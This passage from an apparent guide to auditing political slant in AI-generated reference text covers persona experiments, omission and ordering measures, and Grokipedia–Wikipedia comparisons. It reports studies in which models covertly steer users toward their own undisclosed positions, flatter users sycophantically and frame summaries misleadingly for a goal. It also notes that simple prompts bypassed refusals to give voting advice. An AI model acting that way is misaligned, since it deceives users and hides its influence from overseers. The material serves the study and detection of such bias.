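The evidence that personas change emphasis is fairly strong, even though the word lists are noisy. The conservative list for civil rights includes "Dr", "King" and "Reverend", so an article about Martin Luther King scores as conservative whenever it names him. The list of words favourable to colonial rule includes "trade" and "established". The neutral persona used more words from the conservative civil rights list than the left-leaning persona did, and more from the progressive list than the conservative persona did. Noise in the lists may explain this, though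 Saeed and Razniewski attribute it to fuller coverage.

Some lists also share words with the instructions. The conservative persona's instruction includes "heritage" and "stability", which are both on the general conservative list, so a model can score highly by repeating its instructions. The list of words critical of colonial rule shares no words with the left-leaning instruction, which makes the result on Dutch colonisation more convincing.

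Word lists miss framing that doesn't depend on vocabulary. Rearranging whole sentences, for example, leaves every word count the same, so a word list would give both versions identical scores. Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, had a model alter 60 news articles to favour or disfavour someone without changing the facts. The model changed evaluative words in some versions, who was the grammatical subject in others, and the order of information in the rest. Three other models were best at identifying changes to evaluative words. When they tried to rewrite the articles neutrally, they reversed only 1% to 4% of the changes to the order of information.

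The evidence that accuracy stays the same is weaker, because claim precision excludes unsettled claims, and their share varied much more than precision did. In GPT-5-mini's articles on Dutch colonisation, 19.4% of claims were unsettled under the conservative persona and 27.9% under the left-leaning one. Those claims may be true but obscure, or they may be invented.

A small change in precision can also be a large change in the error rate. DeepSeek's articles on Babylon had a precision of 98.8% under the conservative persona and 95.3% under the neutral one. The share of refuted claims, among those the evidence settled, therefore nearly quadrupled from 1.2% to 4.7%. The difference may be due to chance, since the researchers report no significance test for precision. The samples also contained different subjects, because the share of subjects with a Wikipedia page varied between personas. The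 judge was least reliable on refuted claims, where a human checker agreed with 82% of its Wikipedia-based verdicts.

Checking only about ten claims per article can also miss disagreements. The left-leaning and conservative accounts of the Cultivation System differ in fact rather than emphasis, and they are hard to reconcile.

Checking claims one at a time also can't detect a false impression created by the way true claims are put together. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a model retell accurate summaries of books and television episodes with the events in a different order, which could make an effect look like a cause. FActScore, a claim-by-claim method like LLMpedia's, scored 50.45 at telling the reordered versions from the accurate summaries, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The reordered versions misrepresent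 the sequence of events, so they mislead more than a typical change of emphasis does.

Omission is the largest gap, because LLMpedia has no list of facts that each article should contain. Which facts an article omits can matter as much as how many. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of what happens to facts when several models discuss a news article, notes that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading.

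*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) asked 12 model configurations to summarise three facts in favour of a decision and three against it, in 160 scenarios such as choosing an insurance plan. Only the system message changed, from a neutral request to a role with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. All six facts appeared in 96.8% of the neutral summaries and 92.9% of those written with a goal, so the goal led to few omissions. But with a goal, all 12 configurations tended to put favourable facts earlier, 11 of them significantly, and all 12 used significantly more favourable wording. In one summary, an $8,900 limit on a family's yearly costs became "just $8,900".

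Two of their measures can be applied to the Harnwick entries. Selection is the share of favourable facts included minus the share of unfavourable ones. Entry A includes all three favourable facts and one of the three unfavourable ones, so it scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and Entry B scores −0.67. For order, the researchers check which fact comes first in each pair of one favourable and one unfavourable fact that appears in both texts. The only such pair here is traffic and shop visits. Traffic comes first in Entry A, which scores 1, and second in Entry B, which scores 0. The two entries differ widely on both measures, although their claim precision is the same.

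To test whether such differences mattered to people, two annotators compared pairs of summaries without knowing which one had been written for the goal. In 56% of their judgements on the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, the summary written for the goal gave a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted, compared with 14% for the 25 pairs with the lowest scores. A context can therefore lead a model to write a summary that misleads readers while keeping nearly all the facts, and unchanged claim precision doesn't rule this out.

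### A procedure for repeating the test

1. Choose the subjects before generating anything. Thirty per topic is a reasonable start, with as many again on control topics. The minimum depends on the number of tests. If an instruction does nothing, the probability that all n subjects shift in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. With LLMpedia's threshold of 0.000077, even a perfectly consistent effect needs 15 subjects to count as significant. With five tests and a threshold of 0.01, it needs eight. Real effects are less consistent, so a usable test needs more.

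2. Check separately whether the instruction changes which subjects the model chooses to write about. LLMpedia's word counts cover only subjects that all three personas chose, so they miss this kind of selection.

3. Write a neutral instruction that differs from the suspect one only on the point at issue. In *JANUS* the neutral message also told the model to use only the supplied facts, so the researchers had to run a further test without that sentence. If the suspect instruction is a persona, try several wordings. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of models' political positions, found that longer persona descriptions typically moved larger models further from their default. Most runs also moved slightly towards the centre when a reminder told the model it was taking a political test, so the instruction shouldn't mention the audit.

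4. Generate several articles per subject under each instruction, at the temperature the real product uses. LLMpedia has only one article per subject and persona in each model's run, at temperature 0, so some of the difference between any two versions of "Malay people" may be chance. Five articles each would give a better estimate. Average them before testing, because five articles on one subject are not five independent subjects. A second batch under the neutral instruction shows how much two batches differ when nothing has changed.

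5. Read a sample before counting anything. In one of LLMpedia's DeepSeek runs, the article on Babylon ended up repeating itself, and a fault like that can distort any word count.

6. List the important facts from independent sources, then record which ones each article includes, in what order and with what attribution. Use word lists as a supplement. Check claims on the same subjects under each instruction, and report the unsettled share along with precision. Human raters and LLM judges should not know which instruction produced which text.

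7. For each measure, subtract the neutral score from the other score for every subject and average the differences. Giannouris and colleagues then used a sign-flip test. A program randomly reverses the signs of the differences and recalculates the average, many thousands of times. The p-value is roughly the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

8. Correct for the number of tests. Bonferroni is strict and can miss real effects when there are many measures. Giannouris and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position k, that is no greater than 0.05 × k/m. That result and all those before it count as significant. For example, if five tests give 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.20 and 0.60, Bonferroni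 accepts only the first, but Benjamini–Hochberg accepts the first three.

9. Report the size of each effect for each model, alongside the result for the control topics. If an instruction removes the shopkeepers' figures from 25 of 30 articles and the neutral instruction removes them from 5, an editor has good reason to change the instruction. The test cannot show that the instruction caused the omission in any particular article, since 5 of the 30 would have lacked the figures anyway.

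## Testing whether a model favours its own position

Comparing articles written with and without an instruction can't reveal a slant that both versions share. If training has left a model inclined to approve of congestion charges, its Harnwick entry may favour the charge even under a neutral instruction. To detect this latent bias, an auditor could make the model choose a side, then check whether its other writing on the subject leans the same way.

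Pradhan and colleagues did this with their 220 contested questions. There were 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software engineering, and 20 on how far to trust AI. Examples include whether governments should cancel student debt and whether passengers may stand up as soon as their plane lands. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open-weight models Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B.

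### Four requests about one question

Each question came with two opposing one-sentence answers. In the forced choice, the model read both and had to say which one it would side with. The researchers repeated this six times per question and varied the order of the answers. They treated the result as the model's position, meaning only this behaviour and not a belief. They left out the 13 of 1,320 combinations of model and question in which the choices split evenly.

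They then made three other kinds of request, each in a fresh conversation so that the forced choice could not affect the reply. The advocacy request asked the model for the strongest good-faith argument for one of the answers. In the hypothetical request, the user said they had been asked the question, were leaning towards one answer, and wanted help thinking it through. The advice request was similar, except that the user personally faced the decision. The models answered every request three times for each side.

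Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each reply's stance from −4 (full support for one answer) to +4 (full support for the other). The researchers averaged the two scores and flipped the signs where necessary, so that a positive score always means support for the model's own side.

### Own influence and ask influence

Let s₁ be the score when the user leans towards the model's side, and s₂ the score when the user leans against it. Two quantities summarise the pair:

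m = (s₁ + s₂)/2

d = (s₁ − s₂)/2

The mean of the two scores, m, is the model's own influence, or how far its replies favour its own side whatever the user thinks. Half the difference between them, d, is the ask influence, or how far the replies follow the user. Suppose a model chooses to keep the Harnwick charge. Its reply scores +3 when the user likes the charge and +1 when the user dislikes it, so m = 2 and d = 1. Both replies favour the charge, and the user's opinion moves the score only one point either side of the mean.

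A model that fully agreed with each user would score +4 and −4, giving m = 0 and d = 4. A model that argued for its own side whatever the user believed would score +4 both times, giving m = 4 and d = 0. For a model that supported neither side, m and d would both be zero.

Claude Sonnet 5 showed a less obvious preference in two replies about whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. It had picked "acceptable" in the forced choice. It told a user leaning towards "not acceptable" that this view was probably too absolute, and that reply scored +2.0. Its reply to a user leaning the other way scored +1.5. For this pair m = 1.75 and d = −0.25, so the user who disagreed with the model received a slightly stronger case for the model's side. Both replies began by offering to test the user's view rather than just confirm it, and someone who read only one would have had little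 reason to suspect a preference.

### Similar advocates, different advisers

When asked to argue a side, all six models did so almost without reservation. Pooled across models and subjects, d was 3.87 out of 4, and m was close to zero. Every model can therefore set its position aside, so inability does not explain the differences on other requests.

Those differences are large. The table gives the results for hypotheticals about public policy. The average scores in the fourth and fifth columns are m + d and m − d, calculated from the researchers' figures.

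| Model | Own influence (m) | Ask influence (d) | Average score when user shares model's position | Average score when user opposes it | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 2.93 | 0.11 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 3.34 | −2.74 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 3.09 | −2.59 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.94 | −2.56 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.98 | −0.36 | 89% |
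| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 | −0.60 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly supported whatever the user already thought, which is a form of sycophancy. Grok favoured its own side the most. Its average score of 0.11 for users who disagreed with it may not mean that its individual replies were balanced, because replies that side with the user can offset replies that flatly contradict them. On student debt, all of Grok's replies opened with "No", whichever way the user leaned.

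Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse have almost the same results in the table, and both withheld a verdict in about 88% of policy replies. In the forced choice, however, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that Muse conceals strong positions, while Sonnet's are mostly weak. This difference may matter less to someone judging the text, because the 95% interval for Muse's own influence runs from −0.13 to 0.23, so its positions had no detectable effect on these replies. They could still emerge if an operator's instruction stopped Muse from abstaining.

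The models also favoured their own positions least on policy questions. The effect was more than four times as strong on moral questions, so a test limited to politics can miss most of it. When the user personally faced the decision, d fell by about another half a point on average and m stayed about the same. These users therefore had less influence on the reply, while the model's position had about as much as before.

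### Criticism without disclosure

A second pair of LLM judges labelled whether each reply criticised or praised one answer one-sidedly, and whether it stated a view as the model's own. In hypotheticals, replies one-sidedly criticised the user's view 46% of the time when the model's position was the opposite, and 16% of the time when it was the same. They one-sidedly praised the other answer 36% and 4% of the time, respectively. Of the critical replies, 85% did not disclose that the model had a view. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies, and Grok did so in 1%.

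The share of critical replies whose slant is hard to see is probably smaller than that 85%, but the labels can't be used to calculate it. The judges checked only whether a reply presented a view as the model's own. Grok's statement that governments should not cancel student debt at scale isn't presented as Grok's own view, but it obviously takes a side. The replies about rent are much closer to covert steering.

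The gap between 46% and 16% also has a more innocent explanation in some cases, because some questions were not evenly balanced. One asked what an executive should do with secret access to a competitor's confidential project information. A good adviser would criticise a plan to use the information more often than a plan to leave it alone. A stricter test would use questions where two models take opposite sides. If each model criticises the users who disagree with it, the merits of the question can't explain both results.

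### Reading the position from the activations

With open-weight models, researchers can look for a position that never appears in the text. Their tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's activations. If a is the list of activations at one point in the computation, the probe calculates

P(agree) = σ(w · a + b)

The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the total into the probability that the view in the request matches the model's forced choice. Training finds the weights and constant that best separate requests that match from those that don't.

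Pradhan and colleagues took readings at the end of the user's stated view and at the start of the reply, and tested each probe on questions left out of its training data. On public policy, a probe identified Ministral's side with 0.88 accuracy, against a baseline of 0.53. Ministral's replies to the same questions matched the user's view almost perfectly, so an auditor could have learned very little about its position from the text. Probes also worked on kinds of request and subjects that were not in their training data, so they were probably not just detecting the vocabulary of particular topics.

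A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for requests that conflicted with the model's position from the average for requests that matched it. They then pushed the activations along this direction, away from the model's own side, while the model read the request and wrote its reply. Qwen's average score in hypotheticals went from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's replies also reversed, but Muse's barely changed. An equally strong push in a random direction did not reverse any model's replies. When the models had to argue an assigned side, pushing along the computed direction had little effect.

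This is good evidence that the direction can change advice, but weaker evidence that ordinary advice depends on the direction. The full push was three times the natural gap between the two averages, and deleting the direction left the replies unchanged. The researchers attribute the unchanged replies to the models encoding the same information in several places. The full push also garbled about half of Ministral's replies, although a push half as strong left 96% of them usable and moved them the same way. The probe may also partly detect a general assistant persona. Auditors can't run these tests on closed models because they have access only to the replies.

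### The developers' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that compares replies to paired requests. Anthropic argues that a model fails to respect users' independence if it argues more persuasively for one side or refuses to engage with the other. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request, such as a persuasive essay, a story, a joke or an evaluation of evidence, from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether both replies had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The test separately recorded refusals and mentions of opposing views.

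In November 2025, the scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The ranking partly reflects the set-up, because the Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while Gemini and GPT-5 ran without, and Anthropic notes that system prompts can noticeably change the result.

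The newest Claude models score close to the maximum for even-handedness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes it as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. In October 2026 the company reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result. In its own smaller test, a judge from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of the 36 pairs.

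OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts designed to resemble ordinary use, because multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass cover only a narrow part of it. The prompts span 100 topics, each worded in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the replies from 0 to 1, where lower is better, on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering the sides unequally, and refusing without a valid reason.

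The GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Neutral and slightly slanted prompts produced little bias, while charged prompts produced a moderate amount, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because few people ask politically slanted questions, so it doesn't give the rate for replies about politics.

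A model that argues eagerly for whatever view the user brings can do well on Anthropic's main measure, because both sides get equal help, but OpenAI's test penalises it for amplifying the user's view. Neither test begins by establishing the model's own position. Pradhan and colleagues object that the standard industry test resembles their own advocacy requests, which every model passed, including those that steered users in hypotheticals. This criticism is fair for the persuasive essays, but Anthropic's prompts also ask for opinions and assessments of evidence, and OpenAI's include neutral questions. OpenAI's check for unequal coverage is the most relevant of these measures for reference-style text, but it leaves out web search, where much of the selection may happen.

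### Can a forced choice create a position?

A test that forces a model to pick a side may not reflect how the model normally writes. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of the 2026 US midterm elections in which the research studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI made a similar objection, saying that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

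The consumer apps had refused to answer, according to Сизов (2026) in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, a Ukrainian report on the study. But Tapan Parikh, who leads Convovo, said simple prompts got around the refusals and the recommendations then largely matched the earlier ones. Direct requests for voting advice are rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude.

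Pradhan and colleagues partly answer the objection by checking the forced choice against other behaviour. If the choices were random, flipping the other scores to match them would be random too, and own influence would average about zero. On public policy, its 95% interval excludes zero for five of the six models, all except Muse, so the direction of the forced choice predicts something about those five models' other replies. The strength of a position is less certain, because the contrast between 73% and 4% may partly reflect how emphatically each model writes when it has to choose.

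In ordinary use, answers can also lean towards a side without endorsing it. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary Princeton report by the Algorithms+Elections Project, describes an audit in which 160 people asked election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate, but with memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, or about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, not from their tone or sources. This small shift occurred without users stating their views in the question, and it doesn't show that ChatGPT favoured a side of its own.

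### Models as scorers

All of these tests rely on LLM judges. In the study by Pradhan and colleagues, the two stance judges' scores had a correlation of 0.98, and 97.7% of the pairs were within a point of each other. The judges were not told which model had written each reply. But no human labels exist to check the scores against, and two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes.

Such mistakes affect m and d differently. Suppose the judges mistake one side's case for neutral and so score every reply on a question half a point too low. Scores of +3 and +1 become +2.5 and +0.5. This lowers m from 2 to 1.5 but leaves d at 1, because the error cancels in the subtraction. Findings about how far models follow users are therefore more reliable than findings about how far they favour their own side.

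Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases. Human graders in a similar test agreed with each other in only 85%. The models' grades are therefore consistent, but both models could still be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 passed a pair in which one reply seemed helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. A grader that does this would also be too lenient towards an article that is calm but incomplete.

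### Adapting the test to reference text

The study's results don't measure how slanted a model's encyclopedia articles are. The study tested advice, and the change from advocacy to hypotheticals shows how much the task matters. Its users also always stated a leaning, whereas a request for an encyclopedia article often contains none. The closest evidence is the liberal framing that Shu and colleagues found in GPT-4o's default summaries.

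An auditor can adapt the method, though. For Harnwick, they would ask the model in one set of conversations whether the city should keep or scrap the charge. In separate conversations, they would supply the six facts and ask for a neutral entry with room for four of them. The selection score from the previous section can replace the judges' stance score. If the model wrote Entry A, the result would be +0.67 if it had chosen to keep the charge and −0.67 if it had chosen to scrap it. An average well above zero across thirty or more subjects would suggest that the model's entries lean towards its own positions.

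The side a model picks may be the one with better evidence, which would raise the average without any bias. The auditor should give the same facts to a second model and look at the subjects on which the two disagree. If each model's entries lean towards its own side, the facts alone can't explain the difference.

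## Comparing a machine-written encyclopedia with another reference work

The tests described so far all require access to the model. An auditor who has only the published articles can still compare them with another reference work on the same subjects. Researchers have done this repeatedly with Grokipedia, because nearly all of its early articles have the same title as a Wikipedia page.

### What xAI has disclosed

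Grokipedia had about 885,000 articles at its launch in October 2025. By August 2026 its home page listed over 6 million (DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*). Musk presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considered too liberal and called "Wokepedia". The month before the launch, he said Grok would look at a source such as a Wikipedia page, decide what was true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrite the page accordingly (Fortune, 2025). He also said programmers had told the model to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete" (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*).

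The articles disclose less. According to *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), about 56% of those at launch had both a footer crediting Wikipedia and a public log of the changes Grok had made. The rest had neither. Many articles are labeled "Fact-checked by Grok", as PolitiFact noted, but the instructions Grok follows when writing are not public.

The case is therefore only partly covert. Anyone who follows Musk knows that he wants to correct a left-wing bias, but someone who reaches a single article through a search engine sees impersonal text and a label about fact-checking. Auditors can test whether the instructions reflect this public aim. If they do, articles should lean further right than Wikipedia's, mainly where Grok has rewritten the text.

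### Finding the rewritten articles

The usual way to find rewritten text is to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, 99.8% of the total at launch, and split them and their Wikipedia counterparts into overlapping passages of 250 tokens. They used embeddings to compare each passage with its closest match in the other encyclopedia. Passages with the same embedding score 1, and unrelated ones score much lower. Average similarity was 0.90 for articles with the Wikipedia footer and 0.77 for those without it. Articles on elected officials and controversial topics were less similar than others. PolitiFact found that where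 Grokipedia's wording differed from Wikipedia's, the new text often lacked supporting citations or introduced misleading or opinionated claims.

The footer is a less reliable guide to whether an article was copied than the similarity score. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India had no footer, yet its opening copied Wikipedia word for word, including the typo "Commissioned on 1996". *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) treated every article without the footer as rewritten and all others as unchanged. It found that Grok was more likely to rewrite pages with many references and recent disputes between editors, and more likely to copy the most popular pages. The pattern for disputed pages is probably real, since the embeddings show it too, but the exact probabilities depend on a label that is sometimes wrong.

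Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) studied political slant in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, starting with Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited pages. They kept the 17,790 pairs in which the Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles each had at least 500 words. They combined eight measures of shared vocabulary, phrasing, meaning and style into one score, and the Grokipedia articles fell into two groups, one close to Wikipedia and the other very different. PNAS published the study in May 2026 as *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, and Trinity College Dublin described it as the largest academic analysis of Grokipedia. The figures below come from the preprint.

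An article can be highly similar to another and still be slanted. One of the eight measures, the Jaccard index, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. The two Harnwick entries share 23 of 48 distinct words, which gives 0.48. That is slightly above the average of 0.43 for Grokipedia and Wikipedia, although one entry favours the charge and the other opposes it. Similarity scores can help researchers choose which articles to examine, but finding a slant requires other measures.

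### Rating the cited sources

Yasseri and Mohammadi looked for slant in the news outlets that articles cite. A public dataset gives each outlet a political score, negative for left-leaning and positive for right-leaning. If an article mentions outlet i nᵢ times and the outlet's score is bᵢ, the article's average is:

B = ∑ nᵢbᵢ / ∑ nᵢ

The "bias shift" is the Grokipedia article's average minus the Wikipedia article's. Suppose Wikipedia's article on the Harnwick charge cites a left-leaning newspaper (−0.5) three times and a centrist one (0) once, so B = −0.375. Grokipedia keeps those citations and adds one from a right-leaning newspaper (+0.5), so its B is −0.2. The shift is 0.175 to the right, even though Grokipedia's sources still lean left overall.

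The real articles showed the same pattern. Grokipedia articles that were similar to Wikipedia's had almost no shift. Among the least similar articles, news sources were on average 25% of the way to the left end of the scale on Grokipedia and 31% on Wikipedia. The shift to the right was strongest in articles on religion, history, languages and business. The abstract also lists politics, but the results by topic include it only among the subjects where the two encyclopedias' text differed most.

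An outlet's rating is a crude measure of slant because it doesn't depend on what the cited report says or on whether the encyclopedia cites it to agree or disagree. The study also excluded academic and government websites and large platforms, which Grokipedia uses more than Wikipedia does, so the ratings cover the kind of source Grokipedia relies on less. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic websites and 29 mainstream news outlets among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites, compared with 2 and 40 for Wikipedia.

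Triedman and Mantzarlis measured the quality of the sources instead of their politics. They used Wikipedia's Perennial Sources list, where editors classify 880 websites by reliability.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations of "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations of blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
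| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for Grokipedia articles without the footer and their counterparts | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Nearly 22% of Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics cited a blacklisted source, compared with 2% of Wikipedia's, according to figures DiResta quotes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*.

The ninefold gap between 0.6% and 5.5% exaggerates the difference in how carefully the two encyclopedias choose sources. Grokipedia's articles cite about twice as many sources, so each has more chances to include a bad one. The list is also Wikipedia's own, and Wikipedia's editors try to follow it. (Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which belongs to the foundation behind Wikipedia, as the paper discloses.)

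To reduce this problem, the researchers also used reliability scores that other academics had compiled from several sets of expert ratings. Websites scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Grokipedia's sources are somewhat worse by a standard that Wikipedia didn't set, although the worst ones make up a tiny share of its citations.

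### Praise and conflict in article openings

Sources can change while the wording stays the same, so Hadad and colleagues examined the text itself. They used a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, to label the framing in the openings of 395 pairs of articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. They then compared how much of each opening praised its subject or focused on conflict. For example, an opening with two admiring sentences out of ten would be 20% praise.

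Framing in the two encyclopedias was broadly correlated except in US politics, where Grokipedia's openings contained systematically more praise. The summary in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* mentions less emphasis on conflict in the articles on US politics, but Hadad and colleagues write in their introduction that Grokipedia's language is more conflict-oriented and moralised. The introduction may be describing all three subjects together. The finding about praise is therefore safer to rely on than the one about conflict.

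Openings matter because many people read little else. *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that people read about 18% of the words on a web page. But a test limited to openings probably underestimates the difference between whole articles, because Eibl and colleagues and Triedman and Mantzarlis both found that the two encyclopedias become less similar further down the article.

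Eibl and colleagues scored every sentence in the articles on abortion, cannabis, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. Their classifier, trained on newspaper articles, gives scores from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Most articles on both sites scored on the left, but Grokipedia's were further right on all six topics and reached about 0.6 on cannabis and gun control.

The classifier seems to respond to subject matter as well as slant. One Grokipedia sentence that it labelled left-leaning reports the number of people killed in the Sandy Hook school shooting and the renewed calls for federal action. A Wikipedia sentence that it labelled right-leaning attributes an argument against gun control to a named philosopher. Both sentences could appear in a balanced article. The difference between the sites is therefore more informative than the finding that both lean left, though it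 comes from only six pairs of articles.

### Four LLM judges and 1,394 politicians

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* used a larger sample and judged whole articles. The researchers collected articles from March 2026 about 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world. Four LLM judges (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The researchers measured the politicians' ideology using experts' ratings of their parties on nine dimensions, so the judges' own politics could not affect that measure.

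The judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased, usually in the politician's favour. A regression then estimated how the ratings varied with ideology:

Y = α + β₁x₁ + … + β₉x₉ + (a constant for each judge)

Here Y is the rating, and each x is the party's position on one dimension, measured in standard deviations. Each β is the change in the rating when a party is one standard deviation higher on that dimension and the same on the other eight. On Grokipedia, the coefficient for right-wing economics was 0.221, so politicians from parties two standard deviations apart on economics would differ by about 0.44 points on the five-point scale. A separate regression on the difference between the two sites gave almost the same coefficient, 0.226 in Grokipedia's direction, so Wikipedia's ratings barely varied with economic ideology.

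On gay and transgender equality, both sites contributed to the difference. Politicians from supportive parties received more favourable articles on Wikipedia (0.077) and less favourable ones on Grokipedia (−0.095). Ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

It is harder to tell whether the judges themselves lean politically. Previous tests place most leading models, including Claude, left of centre, and give conflicting results for Grok. In this study the judges differed most in strictness. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%, and all four judges gave the same rating only 24% of the time. Yet each of them found more bias in Grokipedia. Claude rated the bias there 0.24 points larger on average, while Grok, the model that wrote Grokipedia, rated it only 0.04 points larger. Grok's difference is too small to be strong evidence,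 but it makes it less likely that Grokipedia was rated more biased because rival models were judging it.

As with the stance scores in the previous section, an error that a judge makes equally on both articles about a politician cancels out, so the comparison is more trustworthy than either site's own score. Errors that favor one site would not cancel. All four models were probably trained on a lot of Wikipedia text and may treat its style as the norm. The instructions also defined neutrality much as Wikipedia does, although removing that definition left 86% of the ratings unchanged in a sample of 100 pairs.

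The regressions also pool the judges and allow only a constant difference between them, so they don't show whether the tilt towards right-wing politicians would appear in each judge's ratings alone. Claude gave by far the most non-neutral ratings and probably influenced the estimate most. There are no human ratings to check any of the four judges against.

### A wider political spectrum

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, asked whether Grokipedia favours a party or exaggerates everyone's politics. They compared biographies of 1,162 Democratic and Republican politicians in February 2026 and 1,614 in November, five days after the midterm elections. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's lean is its average conservative probability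 minus its average liberal probability.

Two sentences about Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, show how sensitive the classifier is to wording. Wikipedia's sentence reports that DeWine signed a law restricting abortion, and the classifier assigned it a 0.000005 probability of having a conservative author. Grokipedia's sentence reports the same event but begins with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the classifier assigned it a probability of 0.9999996.

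In February, 89% of Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by an average of 0.126. Democratic biographies showed almost no average difference (0.001), because Grokipedia's versions had more conservative-sounding sentences and also more liberal-sounding ones, in almost equal measure.

For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, the researchers could compare lean with a score based on votes, which runs from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive). Lean rose about twice as steeply with this score on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, with slopes of 0.437 and 0.210. If s is the politician's score, the shift between the two sites is approximately:

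shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × s

The shift is zero for a politician with a moderately liberal voting record (s = −0.3). It is −0.07 for a very liberal politician (s = −0.6) and +0.20 for a very conservative one (s = +0.6). Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the spectrum rather than favouring a party. Their equation supports the stretching, but its constant of 0.067 also moves every politician to the right, so the shift in this example is about three times as large for the conservative as for the liberal.

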